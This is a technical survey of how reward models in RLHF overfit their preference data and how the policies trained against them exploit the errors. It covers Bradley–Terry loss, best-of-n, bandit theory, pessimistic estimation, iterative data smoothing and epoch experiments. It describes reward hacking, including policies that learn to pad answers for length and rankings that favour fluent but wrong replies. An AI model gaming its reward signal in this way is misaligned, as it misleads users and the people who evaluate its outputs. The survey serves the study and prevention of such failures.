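# Memorization and Overfitting in Reward Models, and What Policies Learn to Exploit

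## How reward models are trained and what overfitting means for them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person saw two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model, the policy, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is now one of several training stages, alongside fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Reward models are used for qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a reply is helpful or strikes the right tone.

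A reward model's score is an estimate from limited data, and training pushes the policy toward whichever answers score highest, including those scored too high. The harm depends a good deal on why the scores are wrong.

### From comparisons to a score

Two projects from 2022 show how developers collect comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who ranked several answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, so the 33,000 prompts in their reward-model training set yielded several times as many pairs. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The workers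 picked the more helpful reply or, in a second dataset where they tried to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

A reward model usually starts as a language model. The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. According to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the vector comes from the final token of the answer and holds 4,096 numbers in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. If training adjusted only those 4,096 weights, fitting a reward model would be ordinary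 logistic regression. In practice, training adjusts the whole network, which leaves far more room for memorizing.

To get from scores to preferences, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It makes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B a function of the difference in scores alone:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

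A gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% preference. A gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, or 95%. The gap is the log odds, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, describes its reward model as predicting these log odds. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function in the formula above.

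| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A gap of 3 in the wrong direction produces about sixty times as much loss as the same gap in the right direction. The loss never quite reaches zero, so even when the model already ranks a pair correctly, training can lower the loss further by widening the gap. Widening it is fine if nearly everyone would make the same choice, but misleading if the choice was close to a coin flip, because the correct gap is then close to zero. The usual precaution is to train for a single epoch, or one pass over the data.

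Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a comparison share a prompt. So a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better.

### Few labels, and noisy ones

Datasets of human comparisons typically contain from tens of thousands to a few million pairs. Bai and colleagues had about 162,000: 86,000 on answers from their initial model, 54,000 on answers that an early reward model had already filtered, and 22,000 on answers from policies trained with RLHF. Their largest reward model had 52 billion parameters, about 320,000 per comparison. Each label records only which of two answers won, a single bit, so all the labels together would fit in about 20 kilobytes. Training still works because the network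 starts as a pretrained language model and has to learn only what people prefer. The figure of 162,000 also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because one conversation typically supplied about four comparisons and, early in the project, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data.

The labels are also unreliable. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 test comparisons and agreed with them about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Still, 63% is low, and the problem grows as answers improve. Their final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time for answers from the initial model but only 67% of the time for answers from RLHF policies, which were harder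 to tell apart.

Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or lack of time. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check facts, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in values as well as in expertise and attention, while the standard Bradley–Terry setup assumes they all share one underlying preference. Two people who want different things give contradictory labels, and the training data do not show why.

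The Bradley–Terry model implies that some labels will favor the worse answer even if all annotators are identical. If the true preference for the better answer is 73% in each of a hundred pairs, about 27 labels will favor the worse one. A reward model that reproduces all hundred labels has therefore learned the wrong ranking for those pairs.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simpler method is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the starting policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far this selection moves the distribution of answers from the starting policy's. It is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

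For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can rank all possible answers by score and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single random sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n samples then lands at u with density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density, log n − (n − 1)/n, is the KL divergence between best-of-n and single sampling. It is about 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went as far as n = 60,000, which is only 10 nats.

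In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that the same answer almost never appears twice among the n samples. When a policy has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long answers, each very improbable, the formula is close to exact unless n is enormous.

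Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the policy itself. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in the early systems usually proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Then the cycle repeats. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

maximize: average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

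The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores τ points higher than another thus gains a factor of e in relative probability, and a small τ puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answers.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to familiar answers, but some influential experiments used little or no penalty. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001. Divergences were typically under 100 nats, so the penalty typically lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be wholly unnecessary. Gao and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in most of their runs. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so comparing the two methods by their KL in nats means little.

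### Three ways for a score to be wrong

A reward model's score can be treated as an answer's true worth plus an error. Liu and colleagues stress that the error on the answers optimization selects matters, rather than the average error over the dataset. Optimization selects answers partly because their scores are too high. Such errors can come from three sources, which call for different tests and remedies.

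A reward model fits noise when it learns chance features of its training sample, such as a careless label or a phrase that happened to appear in several winning answers. A new sample from the same workers and prompts would have different chance features, so fitting noise makes the model more accurate on training comparisons than on held-out ones. More data of the same kind reduces the problem.

A reward model learns a *shortcut feature* when it relies on a pattern that is in the data but is not the reason for the preference. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model can do well by scoring length directly. Held-out comparisons contain the same pattern, so accuracy on them stays high and does not reveal the shortcut. More of the same data helps only if it includes enough answers that are short and informative, or long and empty. Testing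 for the shortcut directly requires changing an answer's length while keeping its content fixed.

*Scoring unfamiliar answers.* Comparisons cover the kinds of answers that some policy was producing when people labeled them. For other kinds of answers, the reward model's score is an extrapolation, and a held-out set from the same source doesn't measure how accurate it is. Policies do produce such answers. Bai and colleagues trained a policy on about half a million prompts, most of them written by a language model, and found that the policy's scores on provocative prompts reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data.

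It can be hard to tell which source caused a given error. On a test item from Bai and colleagues about how US presidential elections work, their reward models strongly preferred a fluent explanation with factual errors to a reply that admitted ignorance. The researchers suggest unfamiliarity as the cause, because people had written both replies and the reward models had seen only machine-written ones in training. But a shortcut in favor of thorough-sounding answers would have produced the same result, and one example is not enough to tell which cause is right. The sources also combine. For example, length might correlate with quality only up to a page, in which case favoring longer answers does little damage until the policy starts writing two pages.

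The distinction matters because noise may be the mildest of the three. Gao and colleagues analyze a simple case where the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher score then raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of the gain in score, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of the gain is real. In this case the true reward keeps rising with the score and never falls. In their experiments it eventually did fall, so something other than this kind of noise had to be involved. They attribute the fall mostly to answers outside the training distribution.

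John Schulman, a co-author of that paper, offered a different division in a 2023 talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which presented RLHF as a chain of approximations. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert reports the categories as approximation error (the reward model cannot fit people's preferences), estimation error (it overfits its training set) and optimization error (something goes wrong in training the policy). Fitting noise is estimation error, but the other two sources match the categories less closely. Approximation error suggests that the network cannot represent the right answer, but a network that can represent it can still settle on length if the data reward it for doing so. Optimization error, which Lambert's lecture describes as the policy training too hard against the reward model, explains how the reward model comes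 to score unfamiliar answers but not why those scores are wrong.

The last term is also ambiguous. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses it in its usual technical sense, the loss from stopping short of a stationary point of the training objective. Other recent theory treats the change of distribution separately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) first bounds the estimation error without any shift and then analyzes a reweighting method, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates reward shift from the error due to a finite number of prompts and sampled answers.

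### Overfitting and overoptimization

A reward model overfits when its accuracy keeps improving on the training comparisons while its accuracy on held-out comparisons stalls or falls. This can be measured before a policy exists. Overoptimization happens later, during policy training, when the reward model's score, called the proxy reward, keeps rising while the true reward declines. Experimenters who need to measure the true reward often use a larger, fixed reward model in place of people and call its score the gold reward. According to Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Schulman defined overoptimization in a talk as the true objective first getting better and then getting worse.

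Overfitting and exploitation can each occur without the other. A badly overfitted reward model does limited damage if the optimization is light. Best-of-4 sampling, for example, moves at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy and only selects among answers that policy wrote. A reward model can also be equally accurate on training and held-out comparisons and still score length instead of quality, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to pad its answers.

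Researchers disagree somewhat about how separate overfitting and overoptimization are. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, calls overoptimization a problem of measurement, not generalization. Gao and colleagues treat both as cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is performance on a finite sample.

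An experiment by Bai and colleagues favors the second view. They randomly split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, and then trained a policy against one of the models while scoring it with both. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the scores from the model used to train the policy were higher. Since both reward models learned from the same kind of data, neither was in principle a better measure of human preference. So at least part of what the policy exploited was specific to one reward model, which is a failure of generalization in the ordinary sense. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't detect errors the two models share. For example, if both halves of the data favor long answers, the scores will still agree as the policy's answers get longer.

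## Theory: why fitting every comparison exactly misleads the policy

Gao and colleagues analyzed a simple case in which noise never turns the policy in the wrong direction, but they assumed that the noise is equally large for every answer. In preference data, some kinds of answer appear in thousands of comparisons and others in one or two, so some scores are much noisier than others. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) showed that this imbalance alone can make a reward model overfit and lead a policy to the wrong answer.

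The analysis replaces language with a multi-armed bandit, a standard toy problem with a short list of options, called arms, each with a fixed true reward. The reward model is a table with one score per arm, and the policy is a list with one probability per arm.

### One comparison that comes out wrong

Their main example has three arms with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between arms 1 and 2 but only one between arms 1 and 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, arm 1 wins each comparison with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

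Arm 1 will beat arm 2 about 731 times and lose 269 times. The loss for that pair is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed 73.1%, which requires a score gap of log(731/269), or about 1, the true gap. Arms 1 and 3 are compared only once, so the observed win rate is either 0% or 100%, and no finite gap predicts either. The best-fitting scores therefore put the winner infinitely far above the loser. Arm 3 wins with probability 0.27, and a policy that maximizes the score then always picks it, even though its true reward is zero.

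The reward model overfits either way, because it treats a 73% chance as a certainty. Only the unlucky outcome harms the policy.

A KL penalty can't help against an infinite gap, but real training stops at a finite one. Suppose that arm 1 scores 1 point above arm 2, arm 3 scores 0.2 points above arm 1, and the starting policy picks all three equally often. The policy's average true reward is its probability of picking arm 1. As the penalty coefficient τ decreases, this rises from 0.33 to 0.39 at τ = 0.67, then falls to 0.27 at τ = 0.2 and 0.02 at τ = 0.05. Three arms are therefore enough to produce overoptimization. The true reward rises at first because the policy picks arm 2 less often, and falls when arm 3 draws probability away from arm 1. If arm 3 scores more than 1 point above arm 1, the true reward falls from the start.

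Zhu and colleagues turned the example into a theorem for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons. In their setup, the rare pair appears on average once in n comparisons. It appears exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and that comparison comes out wrong with probability at least 0.26, so the failure has a probability of at least 0.09 however large n is. The theorem relies on the rare pair becoming rarer as the dataset grows. If its share stayed fixed, more data would eventually correct the scores.

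The better assumption for language is debatable, but new prompts and answers keep bringing new rare cases. Having many rare arms also makes a failure more likely. If ten arms with a true reward of 0 are each compared with arm 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is about 96%.

### How the gap grows during training

Gradient descent moves each score in proportion to the slope of the loss. When a pair has a single comparison and the winner leads by a gap d, each step adds

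η / (1 + e^d)

to the gap, where η is the effective step size. The fraction 1/(1 + e^d) is the probability that the reward model still gives to the opposite result. It shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so the gap never stops growing. Treating the steps as continuous and starting from equal scores gives, after t steps,

e^d + d = 1 + ηt

After long training, d is therefore close to log(ηt). The gap is 2.2 when ηt is 10, 4.6 when it is 100, and 6.9 when it is 1,000. At a gap of 4.6, the reward model is 99% confident based on one label.

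The gap between arms 1 and 2 stops growing because arm 2's wins produce gradients in the opposite direction. It also settles quickly, since a pair with 1,000 comparisons has an effective step size 1,000 times as large as a pair with one. In gradient descent on the unlucky dataset, arm 3 overtakes arm 1 only after about eighty times as many steps as the gap between arms 1 and 2 takes to come within 5% of its true value. If training stops between those two points, the reward model ranks arm 1 first despite the wrong label.

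### What one gradient step does

Zhu and colleagues also proved a result about stopping as early as possible. If all arms start with equal scores, the model predicts 50% for every comparison, so every win raises an arm's score by the same amount and every loss lowers it by that amount. After one gradient step on the whole dataset,

score(a) − score(b) = α × [(wins − losses of a) − (wins − losses of b)]

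where α is the step size, with constant factors folded in. In the unlucky dataset, arm 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, a net of +461. Arm 2 has −462 and arm 3 has +1. The policy picks arm 1, while full training would have led it to arm 3.

The drawback of this protection is that net wins depend on how often an arm appears as well as on how good it is. An arm that wins 520 of 1,000 comparisons has 40 net wins and ranks above an arm that wins all 20 of its comparisons, which has only 20. One epoch resembles one gradient step in that each comparison contributes to only one step, but an epoch takes hundreds or thousands of steps on small batches.

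In a bandit, each arm has its own score, whereas a neural network computes scores from features that many answers share. Logistic regression on score differences is a closer match, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training this way.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied the case with at least as many independent features as training examples. Some set of weights then fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and gradient descent keeps increasing the weights for as long as training continues. They proved that, as a result, the expected loss on new data grows without limit and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant amount. If training stops at the right time, both the loss and the probabilities approach the best possible values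 as the dataset grows. For a broad class of these problems, any model that fits every label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible accuracy, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

The right stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so developers use held-out comparisons instead. The proof also assumes fixed, normally distributed features, whereas a reward model's features change during training. So the theory supports early stopping in general but doesn't imply that one epoch is the right amount. Testing that requires experiments with repeated epochs.

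### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

Another approach is to finish the fit and then lower each score according to how little data supports it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, developed this as pessimistic maximum likelihood. (Maximum likelihood here means choosing the scores that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss.) Their method assumes that the score is a weighted sum of known features. It builds a confidence set of all weights reasonably consistent with the comparisons, works out the lowest value that each policy could have under any of those weights, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. For a bandit with n comparisons, this amounts to

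pessimistic score(a) = fitted score(a) − λ_a / √n

where λ_a is larger for arms with fewer comparisons.

The method guarantees that the policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if two conditions hold. First, the dataset must compare the best option often enough, a condition called coverage, or the method will mark that option down along with the flukes. Second, scores must stay within a fixed limit. Without a limit, arm 3's fitted score in the three-armed example is infinite, and subtracting a finite margin leaves it infinite. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the limit rises.

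Limiting the scores isn't enough to keep ordinary fitting from misleading the policy. The 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues includes a problem with four options and bounded scores in which ordinary fitting leaves the policy at least 0.1 short of the optimum on average, at every dataset size. The pessimistic method's shortfall on the same problem shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for neural networks, which have no ready-made confidence set. A practical substitute is to train an ensemble of reward models and use their disagreement as the margin. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that a KL penalty works as a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover.

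Later papers reach different conclusions about whether a KL penalty is enough. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can use the fitted scores without any margin if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data cover the starting policy's answers. Optimizing the penalized objective then never multiplies an answer's probability by more than e^(1/τ), so the policy can't move entirely to one overrated answer. But the amount of data in the paper's bound grows as (1/τ) × e^(2/τ). Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that amount by about 650 million, so the result offers little reassurance about training with a very weak penalty.

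*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) found that staying close to the starting policy is not enough when the comparisons don't come from that policy. It studies methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. In its first three-armed example, rewards are bounded and the best arm is well covered. Yet with probability at least 0.099, a misleading comparison leaves DPO's policy more than 0.15 short of the best available one, however strong the penalty. The two results are compatible because this dataset barely covers one of the arms that the starting policy often picks.

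Rashidinejad and Tian's second example reverses the problem. A good arm loses its only comparison, and training makes an initially optimal policy worse. Pessimism does not fix this, since their pessimistic method solves the first example but ends up more than 0.2 short in the second.

### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues wanted a method that would work with neural networks and need no confidence set. Their algorithm, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as training proceeds. Each comparison between answers a and b starts with a label y of 1 if a won and 0 if b won. Two updates then alternate:

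θ_new = θ − α × gradient of the loss under the current labels

y_new = (1 − β) × y + β × σ(r_new(a) − r_new(b))

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters, r_new for its scores after the first update, and α and β for the two step sizes. The second update moves each label partway toward the model's current prediction. A label of 0.6 counts as 60% of a win for a and 40% of a win for b.

The method updates labels and scores at different speeds. Labels move at speed β for every pair, while a pair's score gap moves at α times the pair's share of the data. The scores for a common pair therefore match the observed win rate before its labels have changed much, whereas a rare pair's label drifts toward the model's initial prediction of about 50% before its scores have moved far. In the bandit simulation, α is 0.01 and β is 0.001, so the two speeds are equal for a pair that makes up a tenth of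 the data.

They analyzed the method with two differential equations. Unless every comparison of a pair has the same winner, the only stationary point is a gap of zero with a label of 1/2, so if training continued forever, the reward model would lose even preferences that thousands of comparisons support. The method therefore depends on the step sizes and on stopping in time. Their theorem guarantees accurate predictions for common pairs while the labels have barely moved, but the guarantee is weaker than stated, because the proof bounds the squared error and the theorem applies that bound to the error itself. If the labels have moved by about 1%, the theorem limits the error to 2 percentage points, but the proof only supports a limit of 14. For a pair seen only once, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

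The equations also don't quite match the printed algorithm. When b wins a comparison, the equations move its label toward the opposite of the model's prediction, while the algorithm moves every label toward the prediction. Under the algorithm's rule, training can settle at any score gap where labels and predictions agree. In the unlucky three-armed dataset, if the rare pair's scores move at a tenth of the speed of its label, the three scores settle at about 0.46, −0.52 and 0.06. This ranking is correct, and more training doesn't change it. If the scores move at more than about two-thirds of the label's speed, arm 3 ranks first again. So the printed algorithm is less sensitive to stopping time than the equations imply, but it still depends on the step sizes.

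Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that gives less weight to comparisons the model is unsure about. Its equations have a stationary point at the true rewards, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse and overfitted. They concluded that behavior in the limit may be a poor guide to performance on small samples.

A finite gap does not guarantee the right ranking, either. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) identifies the same drift toward probabilities of 1 and adds a KL term to the reward model's training objective, which keeps the best-fitting gap finite. The paper presents this as a guarantee against overoptimization, but in the three-armed example a lead of only 0.2 points was enough to move the policy to the wrong arm.

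### How well the method worked

The bandit simulation used 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 arms. With ordinary training, the loss on the true preference probabilities eventually rose, and pessimistic maximum likelihood did no better, which the paper attributes to unbounded scores. With smoothing, the loss fell until training converged, and the policy reached the optimal reward even under a weak KL penalty. The simulation used only one random seed, to keep the plot clean, and the paper notes that the policy results depend heavily on which comparisons are sampled. The plot therefore shows that the failure can happen and that smoothing can prevent it, but not how often either happens.

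For the neural-network tests, they replaced the human labels in Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They drew the new labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs, while the test loss with smoothing kept falling until it converged.

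Next they trained a 125-million-parameter policy against each reward model, using the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The ordinary reward models therefore already benefited from early stopping. Even so, the gold reward of policies trained against them began to fall within a few thousand steps of policy training, while with smoothing it kept rising. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two methods produced reward models with similar loss and accuracy, but the resulting policies still differed considerably in gold reward.

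These results favor smoothing, but they are weak evidence for the theory behind it. The theorem requires labels that barely change, but the experiments set β to 0.7, so the original label keeps 30% of its weight after one epoch, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. In practice, the procedure resembles one epoch of ordinary training followed by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers also found that returning to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch helped. This is a form of early stopping, and the tests don't separate its effect from that of the changing labels.

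Later work has focused on the theory and on other ways to update labels. Rashidinejad and Tian object that smoothing does not guarantee that the trained model stays close to the starting model on rare pairs, which matters when the starting model is already good. Their alternative moves each label toward the value where its gradient is zero, so that the model's preferences on pairs with little data stay near where they started. Adding it to their pessimistic method raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by two to four points in all four setups with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. These experiments fitted policies directly to comparisons, so they support the general idea of changing labels but do not replicate the reward-model result.

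In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues called the loss's behavior on unbalanced data the root cause of both overfitting and overoptimization. In the conference abstract of *Iterative Data Smoothing*, they wrote only of "potential reasons", which fits the evidence better. Their account covers variance, the errors that come from fitting noise, and they acknowledge that bias may also contribute. If thousands of comparisons consistently favor longer answers, pessimistic estimation will subtract almost nothing, and smoothing can't distinguish this preference from a sound one. The relabeling experiment can't reveal such a bias, because any preference for length that the 6-billion-parameter model learned from the human data counts as part of the true reward.

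## Training experiments: repeated passes over the same comparisons

Most developers train reward models for a single epoch. Experiments only partly support this practice, because a second epoch has badly damaged some reward models, made no difference to others, and improved a few.

### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

The rule of training reward models for only one epoch goes back largely to the InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2022. Changing the learning rate of their 6-billion-parameter reward model by up to 50% gave similar results, but training was "quite sensitive" to the number of epochs, and the validation loss clearly got worse with more than one. The validation prompts came from users who had contributed nothing to the training data, so the reward model couldn't benefit from having seen the same user's other prompts.

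Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. When the researchers split these rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs together, they also saw overfitting within a single epoch.

A ranking of nine answers contains 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. Shuffling spreads these pairs across batches, so in one nominal epoch an answer can contribute to eight separate updates and its prompt to 36. The pairs are also partly redundant, because if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 independent labels.

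The solution was to treat all the pairs from a prompt as a single batch element. The network then processes each answer once instead of eight times, and all 36 comparisons contribute to one update. Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy and loss.

If the nine answers start with equal scores, this update pushes each score in proportion to the answer's wins minus its losses, as the first gradient step in a bandit does. The top answer has eight wins and no losses, so it gets a net push of +8. The second gets +6, and the last gets −8. If the pairs are shuffled, the network has already adjusted to earlier pairs when it trains on later ones. It can then lower the loss by recognizing an answer that won before, which doesn't help on new prompts.

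Some of the improvement from grouping could also come from making fewer updates. With 33,000 prompts in batches of 64, one epoch takes only about 520 updates. Shuffling the pairs individually would take many more updates unless the batches were correspondingly larger, and Ouyang and colleagues don't give a batch size for the shuffled version.

Later papers often adopt the one-epoch rule by citing earlier work. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because such models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", and cites earlier papers for this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also cites earlier studies and adds that preference datasets are small compared with the model's capacity. A 2026 textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, still teaches "1 epoch only". None of this is independent evidence for the rule, but it means that few developers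 have had a reason to compare one epoch with several.

### Two reports of harm from a second epoch

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, gives the strongest warning against repeated passes. It describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on the second epoch and attributes it to heavy memorization by the reward models. The report gives no curve or score for the collapse, so it is hard to know how large it was or whether a lower learning rate would have prevented it.

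In response, Cohere divided training into two stages with different data:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | About 4 million, of lower quality | About 350,000, of high quality |
| Source of labels | An ensemble of reward models | Strength of human preferences, ensembles, or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Both stages use soft labels, which are probabilities instead of a win or loss. The most trusted pairs get a label of 0.999 and trusted ties get 0.5. For a label y, the loss is lowest when the score gap is log(y/(1 − y)), which is zero for a tie, 1.4 for a label of 0.8 and 6.9 for a label of 0.999. Widening the gap beyond that value raises the loss, whereas with a label of 1 a wider gap always lowers it. Iterative data smoothing has a similar aim, but Cohere fixes its soft labels before training. A network can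 still memorize a soft label, so the labels limit overconfidence more directly than they limit memorization.

The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a widely used test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The score shows that the training recipe works, but Cohere doesn't report how much each part contributed.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trained reward models for three epochs on each of 25 splits of two preference datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. Validation loss and accuracy were best after the first epoch. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. Longer runs did substantially worse.

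In the same experiments, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch. During the first epoch, every batch is new to the reward model, so the training loss is a fair estimate of its loss on unseen comparisons. The second epoch begins with comparisons the model has already trained on. If the model had learned only general patterns, the loss would continue smoothly from one epoch to the next. A sudden drop means the model does better on those comparisons because it has seen them before.

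Before reward-model training, the researchers fine-tuned the language model for one epoch on all the preferred answers, which may have made memorization easier. The network had already learned to produce those answers, so familiarity alone could help it pick the preferred answer in a training pair. The reported results don't separate this effect from the effect of repeating the comparisons.

### Four epochs or four times the data

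Gao and colleagues noticed that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. To test whether the models needed more gradient steps, they compared four epochs of training on 2,000 comparisons with one epoch on 8,000, which takes the same number of steps.

| Training data | Epochs | Validation loss | Accuracy that would give this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 | 56% |
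| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 | 57% |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 | 64% |

Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The last column converts each loss into the accuracy of a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model that is equally confident about every pair. Fresh data lowered the loss about fourteen times as much as repetition did. Training for four epochs didn't change the gold reward, while using four times as much data raised it substantially.

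This is good evidence that lack of data was the problem at this scale, but weak evidence that repetition is harmful, because the validation loss fell slightly over the extra epochs and the gold reward stayed the same. The experiment also excluded careless and contradictory labels, a common cause of overfitting, because a gold reward model labeled every pair by picking the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues chose the range from 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons because performance rises steeply there, which favors new data. Quadrupling a dataset of several hundred thousand comparisons would probably help less.

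### A sweep over one, two and three epochs

The most detailed published sweep is in *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder successor to RewardBench. Most questions in the new benchmark have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The overall score is an average over six domains, including factual accuracy, math and safety.

The researchers trained 120 reward models to learn what makes a good one. They noted that several recently released models were trained for more than one epoch, with no published comparison to support that choice. They started from two language models, Tulu 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used two datasets. The Tulu dataset has 270,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000 selected from existing collections.

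| Starting model | Comparisons | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

In four of the five settings, two epochs gave better results than one. A third epoch never improved on the second. At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch lowered performance by about 3 points.

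Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with identical settings, and the scores within each pair differ by about 1 point. By that standard, the gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points are probably real, the gain of 1.1 is doubtful and the gain of 0.3 is noise. In the Qwen setting, the second epoch barely changed the average score, but it lowered the scores in four domains by 4 to 10 points and raised them in the other two by 13 to 15. One of those two, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers.

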